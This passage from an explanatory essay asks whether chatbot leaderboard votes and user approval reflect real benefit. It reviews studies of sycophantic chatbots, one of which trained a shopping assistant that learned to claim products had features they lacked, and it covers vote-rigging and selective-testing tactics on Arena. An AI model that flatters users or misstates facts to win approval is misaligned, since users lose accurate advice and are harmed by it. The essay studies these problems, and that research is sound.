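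The gap between accuracy and approval is also less direct than it sounds, because the study measured them on different tasks. It tested accuracy with a simulated user, while real people gave their ratings after discussing questions with no agreed answer. The ratings therefore don't show that people preferred false answers to true ones. People may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed, and the same disagreement in a kinder tone might have scored as well as the baseline. Cheng and colleagues found that tone made little difference to how a reply affected people's judgments, but that finding doesn't show how much tone affects ratings.

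Many users dislike flattery when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users complained that every reply opened with praise, and others deliberately proposed bad ideas to see whether the chatbot would object. But people dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted affirmation and said it helped them. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts can't show how common either reaction is, but they do suggest that approving of a supportive answer isn't always a mistake.

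### What Arena's votes show

Cheng's and Naveed's participants each used one version of a chatbot and never saw what another would have said. Voters in an Arena battle see two answers, which should help them notice when one is merely agreeing with them. Some of the Reddit users caught ChatGPT's flattery this way, by giving the same question to Claude or Gemini.

Most battles also have nothing to do with whether the voter behaved well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 public Arena battles and kept the 12,759 in which the user had made a claim. Of these, 18% contained moral or interpersonal claims and 86% contained factual claims, with many containing both.

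An AI grader then judged whether each claim was sound and how much each answer agreed with it. In two checks, the grader matched human labels on 92% and 93% of examples. The table shows how the answers fared with Arena's voters. A battle counts as neither a win nor a loss if both answers were alike in the respect being compared.

| What one answer did more than the other | Won | Lost | Win rate when the answers differed |
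|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Failed to challenge a claim that needed it | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Wrongly challenged a sound claim | 2.2% | 6.3% | 26% |

Voters favoured agreement, but most of that preference was harmless. An answer that let a bad claim pass beat one that didn't 55% of the time, a small advantage. Voters penalised chatbots much more for contradicting them without good reason, and they were right to. A developer who followed these votes would mainly make a chatbot argue less when there was no need to, and would make it only slightly more likely to let mistakes pass.

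Voters' preference for agreement was well above average in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this preference by subtracting the share of battles that the more agreeable answer lost from the share it won. The margin was 8.6 points overall, but 14.2 points when the user had made a correct factual claim and 23.4 points when the user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered wrong. The last result fits Cheng's experiments, which also involved people who were in the wrong and wanted to hear otherwise. The margin was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), so voters did not become more willing to accept disagreement when a mistake could do them more harm.

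Users who had made a false claim but seemed open to correction slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. The paper reports only that this figure and the 23.4 each rest on more than 100 battles. With little more than 100 battles, a margin of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance, but one of 23.4 probably couldn't. A reader might also question whether an AI grader should decide which moral claims are wrong.

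An earlier analysis, *ELEPHANT* (2025), compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and were less direct. They were no more likely to accept the user's version of events. Accepting it is the kind of sycophancy that would most harm someone with a one-sided view of a quarrel.

All of these comparisons are observational, so the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete. Style control doesn't adjust for agreement. As with formatting, measuring how much agreement itself affects votes would require an experiment that varied only agreement.

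### How far could sycophancy move a chatbot up the ranking?

We can use the Arena figures to estimate roughly how much a chatbot gains by agreeing with users. Suppose two chatbots, Yew and Aspen, are equally good except that Yew more often accepts claims it should challenge. A quarter of battles contain a claim, and in a fifth of those, or 5% of all battles, Yew accepts a bad claim while Aspen objects. If Yew wins 55% of the battles where they differ in this way and half of all the others, it will win about 50.3% overall, which gives it a lead of roughly 2 rating points.

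That is as large as the gap between seventh and tenth place on the November leaderboard, so it could change a chatbot's rank, but it could not explain a lead of 50 or 100 points. The effect would be greater on a leaderboard for relationship advice, where Yew would have more chances to take the user's side. Votes on code and spreadsheets would dilute the effect in Arena's overall score, so someone who wanted help with a family dispute would see little sign of it there.

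A chatbot can rank high without being very sycophantic, but a high rank doesn't show whether it will resist pressure to agree with its users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 prompts that pressed them to accept false, disputed or unverifiable claims. Claude Opus 4.6, which was second on Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026, wrongly agreed about 0.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader in HUMAINE, did so 48% of the time.

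People may also get a more sycophantic chatbot in everyday use than the one they voted for. Many chatbots now store information about their users, but Arena's voters judge them without it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points and by 21 points in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

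## Do the answers people like leave them better off?

To find out whether approval predicts benefit, researchers would have to record what people think of a chatbot and check later how the same people are doing. An ideal test would recruit thousands of people who already ask chatbots for help and randomly give each of them one of twenty chatbots from Arena's leaderboard, with its name hidden. They would rate its answers as they used it. A year later, the researchers would check their debts, health, friendships and knowledge, talk to the people around them, and see whether the best-liked chatbots had left their users best off.

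Random assignment matters because people use chatbots for reasons connected with how their lives are going. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that assigned people different ways of talking to a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. Neither assignment had a significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

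The test also has to compare chatbots, not just people. Cheerful people may rate any chatbot highly and also be doing well a year later. Approval would then correlate with well-being even if every chatbot were useless.

The studies so far each cover part of this design.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The closest evidence is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of one chatbot that differed in how hard they tried to befriend the user. To make the versions, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted a fixed amount of it while the chatbot was writing. The friendliest version joked and professed feelings, and the coldest was formal and distant.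 Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the befriending versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell for the befriending versions and rose for the distant ones. Helpfulness ratings were almost the same throughout.

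Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The befriending versions made no detectable difference. For emotional health, the margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations either way, and a difference that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd at most. But users of the befriending versions became sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

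A vote on the first day would therefore have exaggerated how much people would enjoy the friendlier chatbot, and it would not have predicted their health. A vote on helpfulness alone would have been more accurate, because it would have been roughly a draw. On Arena, each voter decides how much friendliness should count.

Familiarity changes people's opinions of other chatbots too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how useful, competent and close the chatbot seemed more than tailoring its answers to the user did. Arena's votes mostly record first impressions, so they largely miss such changes.

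Kirk and colleagues found one respect in which higher approval went with a worse outcome. They had some participants discuss personal and emotional matters with a chatbot and others discuss government policy. The first group liked their chatbot about 4 points more at the start than the second did, but finished the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference in emotional health was very small and came from the subject of the conversations, so it doesn't show that people had preferred the wrong chatbot.

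### Three weeks of being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot's flattery harms users outside the conversation. It reports five studies with a total of 3,075 American adults. Every chatbot was GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

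The first three studies each took a single session. In Study 1, 228 people described a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would want from an AI system or from someone close to them. They wanted far more emotional support and reassurance from a person, but about as much practical advice from either. In Study 2, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one felt it gave them more emotional support and reassurance, but no more practical help. In Study 3, 592 people had the same kind of conversation and then imagined taking the problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work slightly harder to be understood, and felt less need to talk about the problem again.

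In Study 4, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people given the neutral chatbot, those given the sycophantic one felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

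But people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. A random person from the first group would be less satisfied than a random person from the second about 56% of the time. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

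This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can win more approval from its users while leaving them worse off in some way, but it is not strong. Satisfaction with other people was one of many exploratory measures. Of the four main outcomes the researchers chose in advance, only the preference for AI advice over human advice clearly differed from the neutral group. There was no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or how they rated themselves against the average person. General mood didn't differ either.

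In Study 5, which was more like an Arena battle, another 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, and the reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. If Luce's axiom held for these choices, the sycophantic chatbot would win roughly 70% of battles against either rival, a lead of about 135 to 170 points on Arena's scale. That preference is much stronger than in Arena's own votes, where more agreeable answers win 59% of the time and personal dilemmas are rare.

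People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. So most of them wanted something from the conversation other than good advice, and had not mistaken flattery for it.

### Does following the advice help?

A chatbot's advice can only improve someone's life if the person acts on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do, and whether it helps. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

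Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% had followed it. Yet the well-being of the people who had discussed a problem, which the researchers calculated from ten questionnaires, was no better than the hobby group's. Immediately after the conversation, it had been slightly worse.

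People who followed the advice gave answers about one point higher than those who ignored it when asked, on a five-point scale, whether it had made them feel better. Their well-being had also improved more. But both differences were just as large among people given a tip about a hobby, so they don't show that the advice itself worked. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who were ready to make a change were going to feel better anyway.

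The version of GPT-4o that had information about the user did slightly better than the rest. People followed its advice more often (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher on the combined score. Those who followed the personalised advice also gave it more credit for making them feel better. Opinions and well-being were therefore both better for this version, but people gave these opinions weeks later, after they had seen how things turned out.

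The trial can't show that chatbot advice is worthless. It had no group that went without a conversation, so both kinds of conversation may have helped. Three weeks is also too short for most career advice to produce results, and Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. They also screened out potentially harmful replies, about 0.09% of the total.

### Conversations that users rated highly

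Trials like these leave out the people most at risk, partly for ethical reasons. Anthropic has studied real conversations with Claude, which include some of these people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that someone comes to hold false beliefs, or makes judgments or takes actions that don't fit their own values. Examples include a user who suspects a conspiracy and hears from the chatbot that the evidence confirms it, and a user who has the chatbot write every message to a romantic partner.

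A transcript rarely shows what happened after the conversation, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for such harm. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

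The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held within each subject area, so it arose not only because people give higher ratings when they talk about relationships.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and many of these users said they regretted what they had done. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and later felt that it didn't sound like them. People can mark a chatbot down for a bad result only if they recognize it as bad, and people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory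 usually don't.

These ratings are weaker evidence than a trial because they cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give a rating, and don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, using the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers did little to change how common such replies were. So the company's training signal was less skewed towards disempowering replies than its users' ratings were, but it did not correct the problem.

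### Ratings after the consequences

Those regretful users suggest a simple remedy, which is to ask people for their opinion later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this should help. They define the benefit of a conversation as the sum of everything that follows from it:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is how well things go for the user immediately after the conversation, r₁ how well they go one step later, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later results less weight. When the woman with the loan votes, none of these results has happened yet, so she has to predict U, partly from what the chatbots have just told her. Answer B can win her vote by making her more optimistic about paying off the loan, even if the advice is bad. If she votes two years later, B can do well only if her decision turned out well.

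Liang and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. An AI model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations. It chose as soon as the conversation ended for one copy, but for the other it first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase. Waiting to see how real customers' purchases turned out would have been slow, and the simulation only has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer.

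Then 200 people tried the resulting chatbots. Each had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about product features only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, if anything. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers scored each decision as −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the maximum given for the lowest price.

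| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were practically equal. But one had learned to say that products had features they lacked, and it left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. If we treat the ratings as normally distributed and turn them into battles, the worse chatbot would lead by about 10 points before people knew the outcome, well within the margin of error. Afterwards it would trail by more than 150 points.

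People who were more satisfied at first with the chatbot trained on hindsight also tended to have made better purchases, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. How well approval tracks people's interests may therefore depend on how hard developers have trained their chatbots to win approval.

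The shop purchase was easy to judge in hindsight because one fact settled whether it was a success. Most advice is harder to judge afterwards. If the woman puts her money into her pension and the stock market falls, she may blame good advice for bad luck, and she will never know what would have happened if she had paid off the loan instead. Averaging over many people would cancel out much of the luck, but only if they had bad luck at different times.

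More recent work has applied hindsight to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a training method in which a second copy of the agent re-evaluates each action using information about what followed, and the agent learns from the difference. *RELACE* (2026) waits until the end of a task and measures how much the probability the agent assigns to each step changes when it is given the result. Both methods use consequences that a computer can record immediately within a task, such as whether an action succeeded, and neither tracks what happens to a user. Sharma and colleagues list training on users' long-term outcomes among the ideas that still need research.

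### When approval and benefit agree

Several studies found that people preferred the tool that helped them more. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two followed a structured plan, and the third had only minimal instructions. Users of the structured versions were more satisfied, felt better prepared and were more likely to want to use the tool again. Clinicians who independently reviewed the conversations also found the structured versions more thorough, better suited to each patient and about as safe as the third. Patients know what is worrying them and can tell whether they now have a list of questions to ask, so they had some basis for judging the chatbots. These results don't show whether their health improved.

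*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot with a written questionnaire and a control group, and checked people's progress towards their goals after two weeks. The chatbot helped. People were also more willing to recommend it than the control group was to recommend its own activity, but the gap shrank from 0.86 standard deviations on the first day to 0.32 two weeks later. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot after a breakup rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.9 out of 10, while people who only filled in a survey rated the survey at 5.8. The chatbot also reduced distress, and the reduction lasted until the follow-up a week later.

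Both of these studies compared the chatbot with a form or with nothing. They show that people can recognise useful help when the other option is much worse, which is easier than ranking two good chatbots.

Sometimes the pleasure of the conversation is itself the benefit. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes than after writing in a journal about the same topic. Bentham would have counted that as a benefit, whatever happened afterwards. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the extra lift in mood from the befriending versions shrank over the month.

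*The RealHumanEval* (2024) studied 243 programmers working with help from different AI models. It recorded how often they accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code, which are common signs of approval. These measures correlated with how helpful the programmers thought the model was, but not necessarily with how well they did the work. Being able to test code ought to make programmers' approval more reliable, but people often accept code before they run it, so their approval may come too early to reflect whether it works.

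### Could a trial tell real products apart?

Most of these studies compared versions of one model that the researchers had deliberately made different. Ibrahim and colleagues had to use a second AI step to remove validating language from their neutral chatbot, because ordinary models already tend to agree with users. Two commercial chatbots differ less than these versions did, so choosing one over the other would probably have a smaller effect on a person's life.

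Only very large trials can reliably detect small effects. Researchers would need around 400 people per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction, and about 6,300 per chatbot for a difference of 0.05. Detecting the smaller difference in the ideal test with twenty chatbots would take more than 125,000 people, which is beyond most university budgets but a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could measure later outcomes in the trials it already runs before a release.

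Participants would also drop out of a longer trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Those who had kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being and less contact with other people. Only 37% answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but couldn't observe how the others were doing. They also hadn't assigned anyone to use a companion, so some people may have turned to chatbots because they were already losing touch with friends.

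Self-reported wellbeing is also hard to interpret here, because a chatbot that keeps telling people they are right may change how they answer a questionnaire as well as how they live. The lower social satisfaction in Ibrahim's trial could mean that people's friendships had got worse, or that the same friendships now compared badly with a chatbot that never objected. Bank balances, exam results and reports from friends are less prone to this problem, but the trials of personal advice and companionship relied mainly on self-reports.

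## Can voters or companies distort the ranking on purpose?

The voters described so far have been sincere. The woman with the loan may choose answer B for a poor reason, such as its table or its praise, but she does think it is better. An employee of the company behind B might instead vote strategically, recognising its style and choosing it without reading either answer, to push the company's chatbot up the leaderboard. A company can also raise its rank without any insincere votes, by choosing which versions of its chatbot people get to judge.

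Better information might help the woman vote well, and tighter security might stop the employee. Neither would affect the company, because the people voting for its chatbot are honest.

### When does it pay to lie?

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that voters can sometimes gain by lying under almost every voting rule. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

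The same thing can happen on a leaderboard. In the earlier example of Elm, Fir and Hazel, 60% of voters liked Elm best, but Fir came first because everyone preferred it to Hazel. Suppose some of Elm's supporters start lying in battles between Fir and Hazel, where Elm does not appear, by voting for Hazel. Once more than a third of them do this, Fir's average win rate drops below Elm's 60% and Elm takes first place.

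Because Arena combines votes on many pairs of chatbots into one ranking, voters can gain by voting for the chatbot they like less. If there were only two chatbots, nobody could gain this way.

The theorem does not strictly apply to Arena, because Arena publishes a whole ranking, draws pairs at random and asks for one comparison at a time. Related theorems cover other kinds of ballot and rules that use chance, so these differences don't make Arena immune to manipulation. But the theorems show only that a voter could sometimes gain by lying, and the voter still has to work out how. Elm's supporters need to know which answer came from Fir and which from Hazel, and Arena hides the names until they have voted.

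Voters can't choose which two models they compare. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was 7 points behind the leader. By a rough calculation that ignores Arena's weighting, about 560 false votes for Argon would close the gap. If Argon appeared in one battle in fifty, someone who voted only when it came up would have to go through about 28,000 battles to cast that many votes.

### How many false votes would it take?

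Hiding the chatbots' names protects the ranking less than it seems to. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could identify which chatbot wrote an answer more than 95% of the time. Arena's developers worked with them, and Angelopoulos and Chiang are co-authors.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues used an offline copy of the leaderboard to estimate how many votes an attack would need. Moving one weak chatbot up from 129th place to 128th took 126 votes, and moving it to 79th took 1,246. Mistakes in identifying chatbots raised the number only a little. At 90% accuracy, the same fifty-place move took 1,383 votes. However, this chatbot had started with only 2,443 votes, and few buyers care whether a chatbot is 79th or 129th.

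Random pairing also protects the ranking less than the figure of 28,000 battles suggests, because attackers can use battles that don't include the chatbot they are promoting, as Elm's supporters did. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this on about 1.7 million old Arena votes. Attackers who used every battle could improve a chatbot's rank with only hundreds of new votes, far fewer than they needed if they waited for it to appear. The study also tested several defences and found that none was enough.

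Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested the effect of false votes on a smaller public set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 chatbots. A chatbot usually needed fewer than 2,000 false votes to gain two or three places. With up to 10,000, some chatbots rose 20 places, but false votes then made up about a tenth of the total. On Arena's current text leaderboard, a tenth of the votes would be more than 900,000.

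They also tested two ways of raising a chatbot's rank without dishonest votes. One is to ask only questions that suit it, for example in a language that its rivals handle badly. The other is to add more chatbots that lose to it but beat its rivals. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen third chatbot lifted one contestant from 19th place to fourth, though most gained between one and seven places. On Arena, only someone who can get chatbots listed could try the second method. In April 2026, Arena accepted any model that was generally available to the public (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). By October, it had narrowed this to "first-party foundation models", which should make it harder to fill the list with copies.

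None of these researchers attacked the live site. Their results show what an attack might cost, not that anyone has carried one out.

Arena's defences make attacks harder. Before the work with Huang and Nasr's team, it already blocked bots, limited how fast a visitor could vote and looked for malicious users. Because of that work, it began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how much the rankings are affected by false votes that the filters miss. A filter for unusual patterns may also discard sincere votes from people with unusual tastes.

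In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimate how much each vote affects the scores, without refitting the ranking every time, and then search for the smallest set of changes that would alter a result. Defenders can use this method as well as attackers. Earlier work looked at removing votes, and they extended it to reversing and adding them. In the same public set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three or adding nine was enough to change first place.

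They also applied a stricter test, counting the changes needed to put the lower of two neighbouring chatbots ahead by more than the margin of error. Around 22nd place in the same data, reversing one vote swapped two neighbours, but giving the lower one a clear lead took twelve. Across seven datasets, a clear lead required about 13 times as many changes as a swap, on average.

The ranking as a whole was much more stable than any single position. Thirty random changes hardly affected it. Even thirty carefully chosen reversals left a rank correlation of about 0.985 with the original, meaning only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of chatbots changed order. An attacker who can change only a few votes can therefore take a particular place but can't change most of the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that when a result depends on a few votes, leaderboard operators should report it more cautiously,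 collect more votes on the chatbots concerned, or delay the update.

### Can a rule make honesty pay?

A leaderboard could use a voting rule that gives voters no reason to lie, rather than trying to catch those who do. Economists call a rule strategyproof if lying never gets a voter a better result than voting honestly. For example, letting one randomly chosen voter decide the whole ranking is strategyproof, but the ranking then depends on chance.

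In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what developers give up by using such rules when they train a chatbot on people's choices. They first showed that with an existing training method, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody really cares about.

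With *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the benefit that the best possible chatbot would give the group. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be useless. The 1/*k* limit is a worst case, and ordinary groups might lose much less.

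Voters have less to gain from lying when they disagree only about how much of something they want and the result is the median, or middle value, of their answers. Suppose five people want chatbot answers of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500 words. The average is 250 words and the median is 200. If the person who wants 500 claims to want 5,000, the average jumps to 1,150 but the median stays at 200. That person could move the median only by asking for fewer than 200 words, which would make answers shorter still.

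Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer. Under some further assumptions, a rater gains very little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one with more raters and comparisons. But the method needs many varied comparisons from every rater, more than most leaderboard visitors provide.

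*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging raters an amount that depends on everyone's reports, set so that each rater does best by reporting truthfully. A government might impose the charge through taxes, or an AI company through its payments to raters. Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers, and most would presumably leave if the site started charging them.

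### The chatbot that voters never got

Companies have more to gain from a high rank than almost any voter, and the best-known case of a misleading rank involved no known false votes. In April 2025, Meta released a chatbot model called Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version had reached second place on Arena, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one Meta released.

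Meta had disclosed this only in the fine print, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the site. By 12 April that version was 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that the differences in score between models were often marginal. The fall of thirty places therefore makes the gap in score look larger than it was.

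Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat, and it denied having trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

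The votes probably recorded accurately what people thought of the experimental chatbot, but it was a mistake to treat its rank as information about a different chatbot.

### Why the best of many tests scores too high

Meta had tried out many other versions first. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models. They found 27 unreleased chatbots from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard under code names between January and March 2025. Sixteen more from Meta were on the leaderboard for images. A developer could see how each version scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and several of the other researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

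To see why this inflates scores, suppose a company secretly submits *N* identical copies of one chatbot and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the one that unlimited votes would give, plus an error due to chance. The errors would cancel out if the company published the average, but by publishing the highest score it picks out the luckiest error:

expected published score = true score + σ × E(*N*)

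Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and E(*N*) is the expected value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. Judging by the margins of error on Arena's current leaderboard, σ is about 6 points for a chatbot with 3,000 votes.

| Identical copies tested | E(*N*) | Expected gain from luck, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.2 |
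| 27 | 2.00 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13.5 |

Extra copies help less and less, and collecting four times as many votes on each copy would halve every gain in the table.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the live site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models fell between them. LMArena objected that the scores were consistent because their margins of error overlapped. That was correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from such random differences.

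In practice, a company's versions differ. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best performer should score about 42 points above their average. About 38 of those points would reflect a real difference in how much voters like it, and the rest would be luck.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain from luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's 13.5. It also says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the record, 3,000 new votes would halve an 11-point gain, and 27,000 would reduce it to about one point.

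Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains. Their paper gives two figures from simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena said the 100-point figure reflected how much variation the researchers had chosen to put into the simulation. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the effect, because ten versions could produce a 100-point gain only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, and luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 6.

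But even 11 points can matter for a new chatbot when the gap between first and second place is 7 and the press is paying attention. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind LMArena's reply, distinguishes a lucky score from a version that really is better, and argues that helping companies find the better one is part of a benchmark's job. New votes will not remove the larger part of the gain, the 38 points that come from finding a better version, because voters do prefer that version. A company that tests 27 versions can therefore outrank one that is equally good at building chatbots but tests only one.

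LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Singh and colleagues found no private tests from academic labs. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of versions its maker had tested and their scores. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three.

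Arena has adopted neither proposal. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, companies may still test several versions before a release, and Arena gives them the results privately. But it has made other changes:

- Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a score "preliminary" if the chatbot had an anonymous test before its release, until enough new votes come in.
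- A company that wants a score for a chatbot before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can test it again.
- Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end.
- Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found 205 that it had all but stopped showing, when only 47 were officially listed as retired.

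In April 2026 the policy also let a company choose the standing instructions for its public model on the site, but by October the policy no longer included the sentence allowing this.

The written confirmation addresses the Maverick problem, and the label warns readers about luck. But readers can't tell from either how many earlier versions of a chatbot its maker tried.

### Who gets the questions?

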